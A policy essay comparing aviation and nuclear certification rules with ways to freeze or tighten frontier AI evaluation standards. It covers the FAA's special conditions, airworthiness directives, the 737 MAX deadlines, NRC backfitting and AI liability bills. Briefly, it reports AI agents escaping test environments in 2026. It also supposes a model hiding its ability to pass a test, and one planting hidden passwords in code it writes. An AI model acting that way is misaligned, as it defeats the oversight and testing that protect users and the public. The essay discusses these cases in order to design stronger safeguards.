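In June 2026, the FAA proposed turning many of its recurring exceptions into general rules for large airplanes. It expects the change to reduce the cost and time of certification while maintaining or increasing safety. Under the current process, an applicant may have to supply extra data, and the FAA may have to analyze it, before they can settle the certification basis. Some of the rules a manufacturer must meet can therefore remain unsettled long after the application date that was meant to freeze them.

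The subjects are mostly mundane. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists lavatory fire protection, emergency exit signs, medical stretchers and executive jet interiors, among others. One proposed rule would require propeller airplanes to have a way to stop pilots from moving a power lever below flight idle in the air, unless the FAA has certified the airplane for that. The FAA extended the comment deadline from 25 August to 24 September, according to its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*.

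The proposal would codify frequent exemptions as well as special conditions, so it would loosen some standing requirements and tighten others. By default, the new rules would bind only manufacturers that applied after the rules took effect. For earlier applicants, the FAA could keep imposing the same requirements as special conditions.

An AI standard could do the same much faster. If a regulator replaced the standard every three months, it could write a special condition for the first model with a new hazard, then add the requirement to the next edition. The regulator would then have less reason to keep issuing special conditions for a hazard it already knew about.

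### Air taxis and the missing rulebook

Special conditions fill gaps in an existing set of rules, but gliders, airships and other unconventional aircraft have no standards of their own. For these, paragraph (b) of section 21.17 lets the FAA assemble a set from the rules for airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, or accept other criteria that provide the same level of safety. Unlike paragraph (a), it mentions no application date. The applicant can't rely on the rules in force when it applied because the FAA had not yet chosen which ones to use.

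Electric air taxis show how badly this can go. Many take off vertically like a helicopter and then fly on wings like an airplane. The FAA had defined this category, called powered-lift, more than two decades earlier but had never written airworthiness standards for it. At first, the agency treated the air taxis as small airplanes with special conditions, under paragraph (a), and agreed on certification bases with several developers.

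In April 2022, the FAA switched to paragraph (b), Smart Cities Dive reports. Developers had to change certification bases that the agency had already accepted, according to Flying's *DOT: Internal Strife ‘Hindered FAA’s Progress’ on AAM Regs*. They had settled the rules early and designed to them, as the freeze requires, before the FAA changed the certification route.

In June 2023, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Regulatory Gaps and Lack of Consensus Hindered FAA's Progress in Certifying Advanced Air Mobility Aircraft* found that the FAA had made limited progress for over four years in deciding which route to use. Its staff disagreed about how to proceed, and the change surprised the industry. The FAA disputed parts of the auditors' description but accepted all four recommendations.

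The new route also took time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Archer Aviation's Midnight air taxi took effect in June 2024, more than two years after the switch. In December 2025, the chair of the House aviation subcommittee complained that no air taxi had a type certificate yet. Some people interviewed by the GAO, Congress's audit office, also worried that writing criteria case by case would become too slow if many companies brought different designs.

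The switch may still have been right, because a powered-lift aircraft isn't a small airplane, and criteria written for it should fit better than airplane rules with a long list of exceptions. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, expect certification under paragraph (b) to be significantly faster now that the FAA has published guidance on it. The FAA erred by leaving the category without standards for two decades and then changing its mind after companies had relied on its earlier answer.

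A bill in Congress would require the FAA to publish a stable policy on the subjects that commonly need special treatment, along with expected timelines for each stage. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2026 but amended it to make the timelines explicitly non-binding. According to Inman and colleagues, the bill would also let the FAA exclude complex issues from the timelines, and those are likely to cause the longest delays.

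Frontier AI is closer to the air taxis than to an ordinary airliner, because regulators have little experience of the product and no long-established rules for it. If a government promised developers a freeze before deciding what kind of test to use, it might have to break the promise in the same way.

### Orders to fix what is already flying

After approval, the FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The agency issues one when it finds such a condition in an aircraft, engine or propeller and thinks others of the same design are likely to have or develop it. Nobody may then operate an affected aircraft without complying, even if the design met every rule in its original certification basis.

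Much of the evidence of unforeseen hazards comes from manufacturers. Under the eCFR text, they must report listed failures, such as engine failures and fires caused by faulty equipment, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. If existing aircraft need correcting, the manufacturer must also send the FAA the data it needs to issue an airworthiness directive.

In a typical recent case, the FAA (2026) received a report that an improper repair had made a batch of fan blades for certain Rolls-Royce engines more likely to crack. A few days after withdrawing an earlier proposal for the same engine models (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Engines*, 2026), it proposed that operators replace those blades. It gave the public 45 days to comment, so an airline that disagrees can argue about the specific batch and repair.

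Some hazards affect many designs at once. TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996 after fuel vapor ignited in a tank, killing all 230 people aboard. In 2001, the FAA required manufacturers of most turbine-powered airliners to review their fuel tanks against current ignition rules and develop any needed changes. The order covered designs approved as far back as 1958. It also covered manufacturers whose applications were still pending, although the rules in force when they applied were less strict.

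Manufacturers had 18 months to complete the review. They could get more time to develop the changes, but only if they had finished the review on time and identified what needed changing. A manufacturer therefore couldn't use the difficulty of the repairs as a reason to delay finding out how dangerous its tanks were.

Since December 2007, part 26 of the FAA's regulations has set requirements for continued airworthiness and safety improvements for large airplanes. Section 21.17 exempts these requirements from the freeze. They can bind the holder of an old certificate, and some apply to every new airplane built to an old design. A manufacturer with a 1990 certificate can keep most of the 1990 rules but must still make the improvements required by part 26.

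### The 737 MAX and the two-year deadline

In the fight over the last two versions of the 737 MAX, Congress overrode a freeze and then partly restored it. In December 2020, after the two MAX crashes, it passed a certification law that barred the FAA from approving any large airplane after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. The U.S. Code requires such a system to distinguish among warnings, cautions and advisories, and to help the crew decide what to deal with first.

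The 737's older alerting system didn't meet this standard. Boeing had already applied for approval of the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, so an ordinary freeze would have exempted both from a later rule. But the 2020 law applied according to the date of approval, not the date of application, so Boeing had two years to get both approved or it would have to redesign the cockpit.

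By September 2022, the MAX 7 was clearly going to miss the approval deadline. The FAA had accepted only 10% of the safety assessments it needed for the aircraft, and Boeing hadn't submitted six of them, according to AIN's *Boeing Preaches Safety Ethic as Work on Max 7, Max 10 Persists*. These assessments analyze how failures in each system could endanger the aircraft. Boeing said it wouldn't let the deadline rush its work, but a cutoff based on the approval date gives any manufacturer a reason to hurry these assessments.

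Boeing also argued that a new alerting system would make the aircraft less safe in one respect, because pilots often move between versions of the 737 and a warning that looks different in each could confuse them. This concern about human error is reasonable, though it also suited Boeing commercially. But if every new version had to match the last for this reason, an outdated alerting system would stay in production indefinitely.

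Senator Roger Wicker proposed moving the deadline to September 2024. Congress instead exempted every application filed before 27 December 2020, which covered both aircraft. The amendment became law on 29 December 2022, two days after the original deadline. In return for the exemption, it required specific safety improvements on the whole MAX family, including aircraft already in service, and made Boeing pay for them.

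| Aircraft | Crew-alerting duty under the 2020 law | Duty after the 2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| MAX 7 and MAX 10 | Full modern system if approved after 27 December 2022 | No full system, but the safety improvements |
| MAX 8 and MAX 9 already in service | None | The safety improvements within three years of the MAX 10's approval |
| Newly built MAX 8 and MAX 9 | None | The safety improvements from one year after the MAX 10's approval |
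| A new airliner whose maker applied after 27 December 2020 | Full modern system if approved after 27 December 2022 | The same |

The improvements address the sensor problem behind the crashes. According to Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*, an enhanced angle-of-attack system detects faulty readings and either blocks them from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. The system also shows pilots which sensor has failed. A second change lets pilots shut off stall and overspeed warnings, which can be false and very distracting when a sensor fails.

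This served passengers better than simply extending the deadline would have. The amendment applies to all MAX aircraft, including those already in service, which the 2020 provision would have left unchanged. It also ended the incentive to rush, because manufacturers cannot change an application date that has already passed.

However, Congress tied the new deadlines to the approval of the MAX 10, a date that depended partly on Boeing. In 2022, Boeing expected that approval by the summer of 2023, which would have required airlines to upgrade their existing aircraft by the summer of 2026. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade Of Trying*), but that didn't trigger the deadlines. It did not approve the MAX 10 until 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), so the deadlines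 are October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for existing ones.

Every month's delay to the MAX 10 gave airlines another month to fly older aircraft without the improvements. If Boeing had abandoned the MAX 10, airlines would never have faced a deadline. Congress could have avoided this by adding a fixed final date.

According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the agency must still evaluate the changes on the other MAX models, make sure Boeing gives airlines instructions in time, and check that operators of US-registered aircraft install the equipment. The FAA's notice to airlines, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, told them to expect the hardware instructions only after the MAX 10's approval.

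### AI hazards that came to light late

AI developers also add hazards to their lists after models are in use. In September 2025, when millions of people had already been talking to generative AI models for years, Google DeepMind introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could use to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the threshold as the product of research into how generative AI manipulates people.

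If a developer had frozen its list of hazards in August 2025, its next model could have gone untested for manipulation. An American-style special condition might not have helped, because it depends on an unusual feature and the model needn't have had one. An AI standard should use EASA's phrase "newly identified hazards", which covers cases like this, where researchers had come to understand an existing danger better.

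Developers don't always agree on which hazards belong on the list. In April 2025, five months before Google added manipulation, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle persuasion risks by other means. Both companies may have had good reasons, but a regulator that let each developer decide what counts as a new hazard would have a different list for each.

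In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels", which are meant to help it find less extreme risks sooner. A regulator could similarly give developers some warning by putting a suspected hazard on a watch list, which would require them to measure it but not to add safeguards. If the evidence grew stronger, the next edition of the standard could set a threshold, and developers would already know roughly how their models would fare.

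Other hazards arise before release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) had escaped test environments and reached other systems. A standard that applied only to released products would not have covered these escapes, even if it thoroughly addressed hacking by customers. Aviation regulates the test stage separately. A prototype airliner needs an experimental certificate to fly, and the FAA can limit where it flies and who is on board. An AI standard could similarly require isolation for dangerous tests, and regulators should be able to tighten those requirements as soon as an agent escapes, without waiting for the freeze to end.

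### What a regulator can take back

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models that somewhat resemble the FAA's power to issue directives. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either to investigate risks on a European scale or to check the provider's compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

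These powers don't depend on when the provider began training the model or which tests it passed. Freezing the tests for release would therefore leave the powers intact, just as section 21.17 doesn't protect an aircraft from a directive.

They work best on a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can block a newly discovered kind of misuse for every user within hours, while airlines have three years to upgrade their MAX aircraft. The developer can also withdraw the model or limit who may use it, as Anthropic had to do when the US government barred non-US citizens from two of its models in June 2026.

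Withdrawing a model quickly can itself cause harm. If hospitals or power companies rely on the model in their daily work, shutting it off overnight could endanger people who never misused it. The FAA faces the same choice when it decides whether to ground a fleet or let it fly for a while with an inspection or an operating limit. For a hosted model, a regulator could start with the narrowest measure that controls the danger, such as switching off one tool, and reserve full withdrawal for urgent dangers.

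Nobody can recall released or stolen weights in this way. An airworthiness directive works because aircraft are large, registered and regularly inspected, and the FAA can find their owners. A downloaded model is a file that anyone can copy, rename and modify. The Commission could order the provider to stop distributing it, and websites might remove their copies, but people who already had the file could keep using it privately. An update with better safeguards would reach only those who chose to install it.

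A release of weights therefore needs a larger safety margin, because the developer may be unable to restrict the model later. In the invented hacking test, better tools raised a model's score from about 12 networks to the threshold of 20. A developer could sell access to a hosted model that scores 18 and restrict it when such tools appeared, but a downloadable model would have to score below about 12 at release.

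Even that margin covers only hazards the test already measures. For a hazard nobody has thought of, the best precaution may be to host the model for several months before releasing its weights, so that testers and users have time to find the danger while the developer can still withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the remaining option is to protect the possible victims, for example by warning companies about the flaws the model can exploit. That can work for software flaws, which companies can fix, but much less well against a biological weapon.

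### Can exceptions be kept narrow?

Critics can argue that a freeze with so many exceptions protects nobody. If a regulator can add a requirement whenever it perceives a new danger, a developer that has passed every published test still can't count on being allowed to release its model. Officials who disliked a company could always find something novel about its model to justify another requirement. In aviation, the FAA can even set aside the application date, and section 21.17 doesn't specify the reasons it may do so.

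Aviation gives this objection some support, but mainly where the rules were missing. The air-taxi developers lost certification bases they had agreed with the FAA because the agency had no standards for their aircraft and changed its mind about how to supply them. Where a full set of rules exists, the FAA routinely writes special conditions without making the freeze pointless. A company designing a networked airliner, for example, knows from earlier projects that it will have to protect the network. Exceptions reduce certainty most when nobody can predict them, and a regulator can make them more predictable.

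Requiring a regulator to show evidence, name the hazard and follow a public procedure can guard against political misuse of its power to make exceptions. In the Rolls-Royce proposal, the FAA cited a report about particular blades, identified the danger as cracking, and asked for comments before requiring anything. To ground a competitor's aircraft for political reasons, it would have had to invent a defect that engineers could then look for. The unsafe-feature test has fewer of these protections, which is a good reason to use it rarely.

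For AI, a repeatable test result should be enough evidence to add a requirement, because some accidents would be too catastrophic to wait for. Suppose evaluators discover halfway through a three-month freeze that a model, when writing software, sometimes leaves a hidden password that would let an intruder in later. The frozen standard covers break-ins but not hidden passwords. The regulator could publish the finding that the model did this in 8 of 200 programming tasks, and require a limit on the rate before release. It should run the same 200 tasks on every other developer's new models, so that the requirement applies to any model with the same hazard.

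The rule that a special condition may demand only as much safety as the existing regulations would be harder to copy. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records and agreed failure rates to use for comparison. For AI, nobody can say what rate of hidden passwords is as safe as breaking into fewer than 20 of 40 test networks. The regulator would have to rely on judgment, but it could at least give the new hazard the same consequence that the standard attaches to hazards of similar severity.

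The public procedure would also have to be faster. A 45-day comment period takes up half of a three-month freeze, and at the current rate the time horizon of new models grows by about a third in that time. European law has a shorter procedure. Before the Commission restricts an AI model, it must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can act first in urgent cases.

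Officials would be most tempted to overuse the exception for urgency. The FAA can skip advance comment on a directive when it has good cause. In 2026, the Citizens Rulemaking Alliance objected that the agency's use of this exception "appears overbroad" for a directive that gave operators a month to comply. The FAA replied that it had allowed 45 days for comment. The group was wrong about that directive, but its reasoning is sound. If the work can wait a month, the public can usually have some of that month to comment.

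An AI regulator could handle this by making every urgent measure temporary. It might block a release immediately based on a test result, but the block would lapse after 30 days unless the regulator had published its evidence, heard the developer and confirmed the measure. If a model's weights will be downloadable, a temporary block works only before release, so the regulator has a stronger case for acting on a plausible but unconfirmed warning than it would with a hosted model.

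## Four ways to set the rules, applied to one model release

Fixing an evaluation standard means deciding who may still change it, in which direction and for what reasons. The hypothetical case below applies four such arrangements to one model release. In each, the developer writes the standard, as developers mostly do now, and files it with a public authority that has some power to add to it.

| Date (invented) | Event |
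|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer notifies the authority of a model in training and files its hacking standard: 40 networks, ten attempts on each, and no release at 20 or more break-ins without filters that block hacking requests |
| 8 February | The developer records the finished snapshot, and an outside tester finds that it breaks into 18 networks |
| 22 February | Someone publishes better hacking tools, with which the same snapshot breaks into 24 |
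| 8 March | Planned release; the developer could have filters ready by 29 March |
| 10 May | The developer retrains the model, which now breaks into 23 networks with the January tools and 29 with the newer ones |
| 14 June | Researchers find that the model sometimes leaves hidden passwords in software it writes, a hazard the standard doesn't mention |

### What happens to the model

If the standard can change at any time, the outcome depends on who acts last. The authority might demand a retest with the new tools on 5 March, three days before the launch. The developer could then raise its threshold from 20 networks to 25 and release the model on schedule, without filters. In May it could raise the threshold again, to 30. In June, the authority could demand a test for hidden passwords, or the developer could declare them outside its framework.

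A full freeze on aviation's terms would hold the model to the January standard for at least three years. The tester would keep using the January tools, so the model would pass with 18 and go on sale on 8 March without filters, although anyone with the new tools could use it to break into 24 networks. Even if the authority treated the May retraining as a minor change, the new version would score 23 on the January test, so the developer would still have to add filters or drop the update. In June, the authority could order a repair, as the FAA does with an airworthiness directive. But if the developer had given notice of a second model in February, that model might not be tested for hidden passwords until 2030, unless the authority wrote a special condition or refused the model as unsafe.

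A short freeze would fix only the threshold and the procedure, for 90 days from the recorded snapshot. The procedure would require the tester to use the strongest public tools and to repeat the test if better ones appeared before release. The model would therefore score 24, and the developer would release it with filters on 29 March, three weeks late. The developer would have little reason to call this unfair, because it had known the rule in advance and a score of 18 was a warning to start building filters. In May, the rise of five networks would trigger a new evaluation, including a check that the filters still worked. In June, the hazard exception would let the authority impose a temporary requirement while it confirmed the finding.

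Under a one-way lock, the developer may not loosen the standard for a pending model, which is one it has notified to the authority but not yet released. The authority may tighten the standard if it gives reasons. The developer couldn't raise its threshold to 25, and the same rule would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The authority could require filters before release if it published the score of 24 by 8 March. Otherwise, the model would go on sale without them, as under the full freeze.

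The lock needs two additions to work. A retrained version must be held to its predecessor's standard, or the developer could call the May version a new model and file a weaker standard for it. The authority must also be able to approve genuine corrections. If five of the networks turned out to have a fault that let any model in, the lock alone would force the developer to keep counting them.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost of a surprise | Goalpost-moving still possible | Dangerous model that could pass |
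|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at any time | The developer if the authority tightens, the public if the developer loosens | Both kinds, up to the day of release | Any model whose developer rewrites the threshold in time |
| Full freeze | The public, until the authority orders a repair | Filing early, and calling a large change minor | One that is safe against January's tools but not March's |
| Short freeze | The developer for new tools, the public until someone finds a new hazard | Arguing over which tools are strongest, or whether a hazard is new | One that hides its ability, or has a hazard nobody tests for |
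| One-way lock | The developer if the authority acts in time, otherwise the public | Tightening for thin reasons, and filing a weak standard at the start | One that meets a weak standard before the authority notices |

A government could combine the last two arrangements, because the lock restrains the developer while the short freeze mainly restrains the authority. It would still have to decide which reasons justify tightening the rules.

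### How the nuclear regulator justifies a new demand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed answer for power plants. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that the agency requires because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Unlike aviation's freeze, protection against backfits usually begins when the agency grants a permit, license or design approval, not when the company applies, and it doesn't expire after three or five years. Under the eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the NRC must go through these steps:

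1. It decides whether the demand is a backfit. A new staff interpretation counts, so the agency can't avoid the rule by rereading a text it has left unchanged.
2. It checks for an exception. No cost test applies if the change would bring the plant into compliance with existing rules or the company's written commitments, if the public needs it for "adequate protection", or if the agency is redefining what protection is adequate. The agency must document its reasons, but in an emergency it may act first and write them down afterwards.
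3. If no exception applies, it analyzes the change. It considers up to nine listed factors, as appropriate, including the change in risk to the public, the cost of downtime or construction delay, any danger from added complexity, and whether the measure is temporary.
4. It may impose the change only if overall protection would increase substantially and the gain would justify the direct and indirect costs to that plant.
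5. The agency's executive director for operations, or a delegate, approves the analysis.

Without the exceptions, the regulator would always have to weigh costs and might leave people in serious danger when protecting them was expensive. In 1987, a federal appeals court held that an earlier version of the rule broke the Atomic Energy Act by improperly letting the agency consider economic costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The present rule dates from 1988. NRC guidance describes backfitting as "an inherent part of the regulatory process" and confirms that the agency does not consider costs under the compliance and adequate-protection exceptions.

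The agency has some discretion in choosing the category. An NRC table of past orders lists three different justifications for three related requirements. In 2012, the agency required hardened containment vents as a matter of adequate protection. In 2013, it required vents that could also work during a severe accident, as an improvement worth its cost. It justified requiring instruments in spent-fuel pools with an "administrative exemption", which isn't among the exceptions in the backfit rule.

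In the invented case, the authority could most easily use the compliance exception. If the developer had promised in January to test with the strongest public tools, the authority would only be enforcing that promise by demanding a retest on 5 March. It could also use the adequate-protection exception if it had already declared that 20 break-ins was the most the public should tolerate.

Without either exception, the authority would have to compare costs and benefits, which is much harder for a model than for a reactor. Suppose a three-week delay costs the developer $30 million, and filters would remove nine-tenths of the risk of a $10 billion attack. If the chance of that attack is 1%, filters save $90 million on average, and the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.2%, they save $18 million, which is less than the delay costs. The break-even chance is about 0.33%, and nobody can estimate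 the risk from a new model accurately enough to know whether it is above or below that.

An AI authority should therefore copy the nuclear rule's categories and written reasons but accept weaker evidence for a temporary measure. It should not copy the provision that bars the NRC from delaying a licensing decision while it completes a backfit analysis. That provision is tolerable for reactors because a reactor stays where it is and the agency can order changes later. If a developer published its model's weights during the analysis, the authority's conclusion might come too late to matter.

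The NRC is now trying to make some late demands harder to impose. In July 2026, it proposed to "raise the threshold for changes required during construction", partly by no longer accepting greater standardization as a reason to change a certified design, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Another part of the proposal is more useful for AI. A company could keep an early permit for a reactor site indefinitely, but time-sensitive safety and environmental information would stay settled for only 20 years unless the company updated it. This would freeze the slow-changing parts of an approval for longer than the fast-changing ones, though 20 years would be far too long for a model test.

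### Writing a standard you will be held to

People write a standard differently when it will bind them. Suppose that in January the developer expects its model to break into 18 networks, but knows its forecasts are typically off by about 6. If it can revise the standard later, it risks little by setting a threshold of 20. If the threshold is binding and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of crossing it, it needs to set it at about 28. The model would then never need filters before its release, even with the new tools. The binding standard would protect the public less than a revisable threshold of 20 that the developer happened to respect.

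Illinois's S.B. 315 will give developers some incentive to write vague frameworks. From 2028, it will require large developers to publish frameworks covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Independent auditors must then confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", in the words of NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A vague framework will make that audit easier to pass than a demanding one would.

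There is a decent argument for letting developers write the text anyway. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. Acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, and waiting could leave society exposed. But verification can't make up for a standard that is too weak. The authority should set a minimum standard, such as a threshold no higher than 20, and let developers choose stricter terms.

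Auditors can help if they can look beyond a company's own policies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want them to judge the company against regulations and industry best practice as well, with the freedom to choose the metrics. A developer that filed a threshold of 28 when its rivals used 20 would then at least have to explain the difference to an independent auditor.

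Regulators have the opposite temptation. A regulator with only one chance to write a standard that will last three years has good reason to ask for everything at the start. It might set the threshold at 12, or require filters on every model, because it expects the models of 2030 to be far more capable. Developers of fairly harmless models would then face unnecessary requirements, which could still miss the real danger. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how the EU AI Act's drafters first targeted particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models based largely on training compute, but developers then began getting large gains from compute used after training.

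Starting with modest rules is safer if the authority can tighten them quickly later. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that agencies can usually update rules faster than legislatures can amend statutes, although courts can strike down an agency's rule on more grounds. It gives the example of California's vetoed S.B. 1047, whose final version would have let an agency adjust the compute threshold from 2027 but fixed a $100 million cost threshold in the statute. As computing became cheaper, large models could have fallen below the cost threshold, and only a new law could have brought them back under the rules.

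Some proposals in Congress would leave standards open to revision. Under a framework Senator Maria Cantwell released in October 2026, a federal standards institute would update its AI standards as risks evolve, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak federal standard could lower protection in states that had required more.

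Companies also have a reason to lobby over when a standard takes effect. If a legislature delays new rules by a year, a developer that releases a frontier model every four months can release three more under the old ones. Illinois lawmakers moved the deadline in S.B. 315 from 2027 to 2028, in a package of amendments that drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The package also added requirements and fees, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone captured the process. The trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

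The notification date a developer would prefer depends on which of the four arrangements applies. Under a full freeze, established developers would want a date early enough to cover every model they had planned, which newcomers couldn't match. Under a one-way lock, notification restricts the developer, so the same companies would lobby for the lock to start as late as possible. Defining notification by a measurable event, such as reaching a set amount of training compute, would make both strategies harder.

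### Should passing protect a developer from lawsuits?

A developer that accepts a binding standard may want protection from liability in return. The case for this protection is that a company can prepare for a published test much more easily than for what a jury might later consider careful. It could also persuade companies to submit to tests that no law requires. But aircraft certification doesn't give manufacturers this protection. Families of people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes sued Boeing even though the FAA had approved the aircraft.

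An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (S.B. 3444), proposed the broadest shield from liability. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a report on the results.

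The developer would also choose the thresholds in that protocol, and would only have to give an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model crossed one. In the invented case, it could file a threshold of 28, test the model honestly and gain the shield. It could skip both documents for the May version if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated. The bill also gets liability backwards, because victims could sue over a $900 million loss but not over a $1 billion loss of the same kind.

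OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The legal scholar Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, another legal scholar, objected that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on fault, and that intent would be very hard to prove. The bill stalled in May 2026, when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

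The U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) is narrower and deals better with changes after release. It would protect developers from claims over errors that arise when licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use AI to serve clients. Developers would have to publish how they tested the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, and warn professionals about its known failures. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, denied that this protection was "blanket immunity."

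Under this bill, a developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If the developer in the invented case learned about the hidden passwords on 14 June, it would have until 14 July. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity only for harm caused by its failure to update. The bill would require the developer to disclose the problem but not to repair it, although a court might consider it reckless to keep selling a model with a known flaw of this kind.

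The March 2025 version of California's S.B. 813 gave civil immunity for harm from models certified by private organizations that the attorney general chose, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The certificate had to be in force "at the time of the injuries", according to a California Legislature analysis. Another 2025 version, summarized by BillTrack50, created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so a victim could still win by proving otherwise. The governor signed an amended bill about independent verification organizations in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but the two 2025 versions are more useful for comparison here.

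Requiring a current certificate clearly improves on the Illinois bill, as long as the certificate can lapse. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. If certification worked like that, the May retraining would suspend the protection until someone had checked the new version. Their own safe-harbor proposal would protect auditors and safety researchers working in good faith, and they warn against creating a liability gap.

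The strongest reason to reject full immunity is that it removes the threat of lawsuits where the test is weakest. Suppose repairing the hidden-password flaw costs $5 million, and leaving it would cost customers $50 million. A developer that expects to pay for those losses will make the repair, but an immune developer might not unless it fears losing customers or the authority orders it to. Liability alone isn't enough either, because compensation can't help people who have died, and no company can fully compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

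Congress may be moving away from liability shields. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability after winning both chambers in November.

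Passing a frozen standard should give a developer at most a rebuttable presumption in its favor. The presumption should cover only the hazards that the standard tests, and only while the certificate is valid for the version in use. A developer that passed the hacking test in March could then use the result to defend itself against a claim about break-ins that month, but not against a claim by a customer who lost money in July through a hidden password the developer had known about since June.
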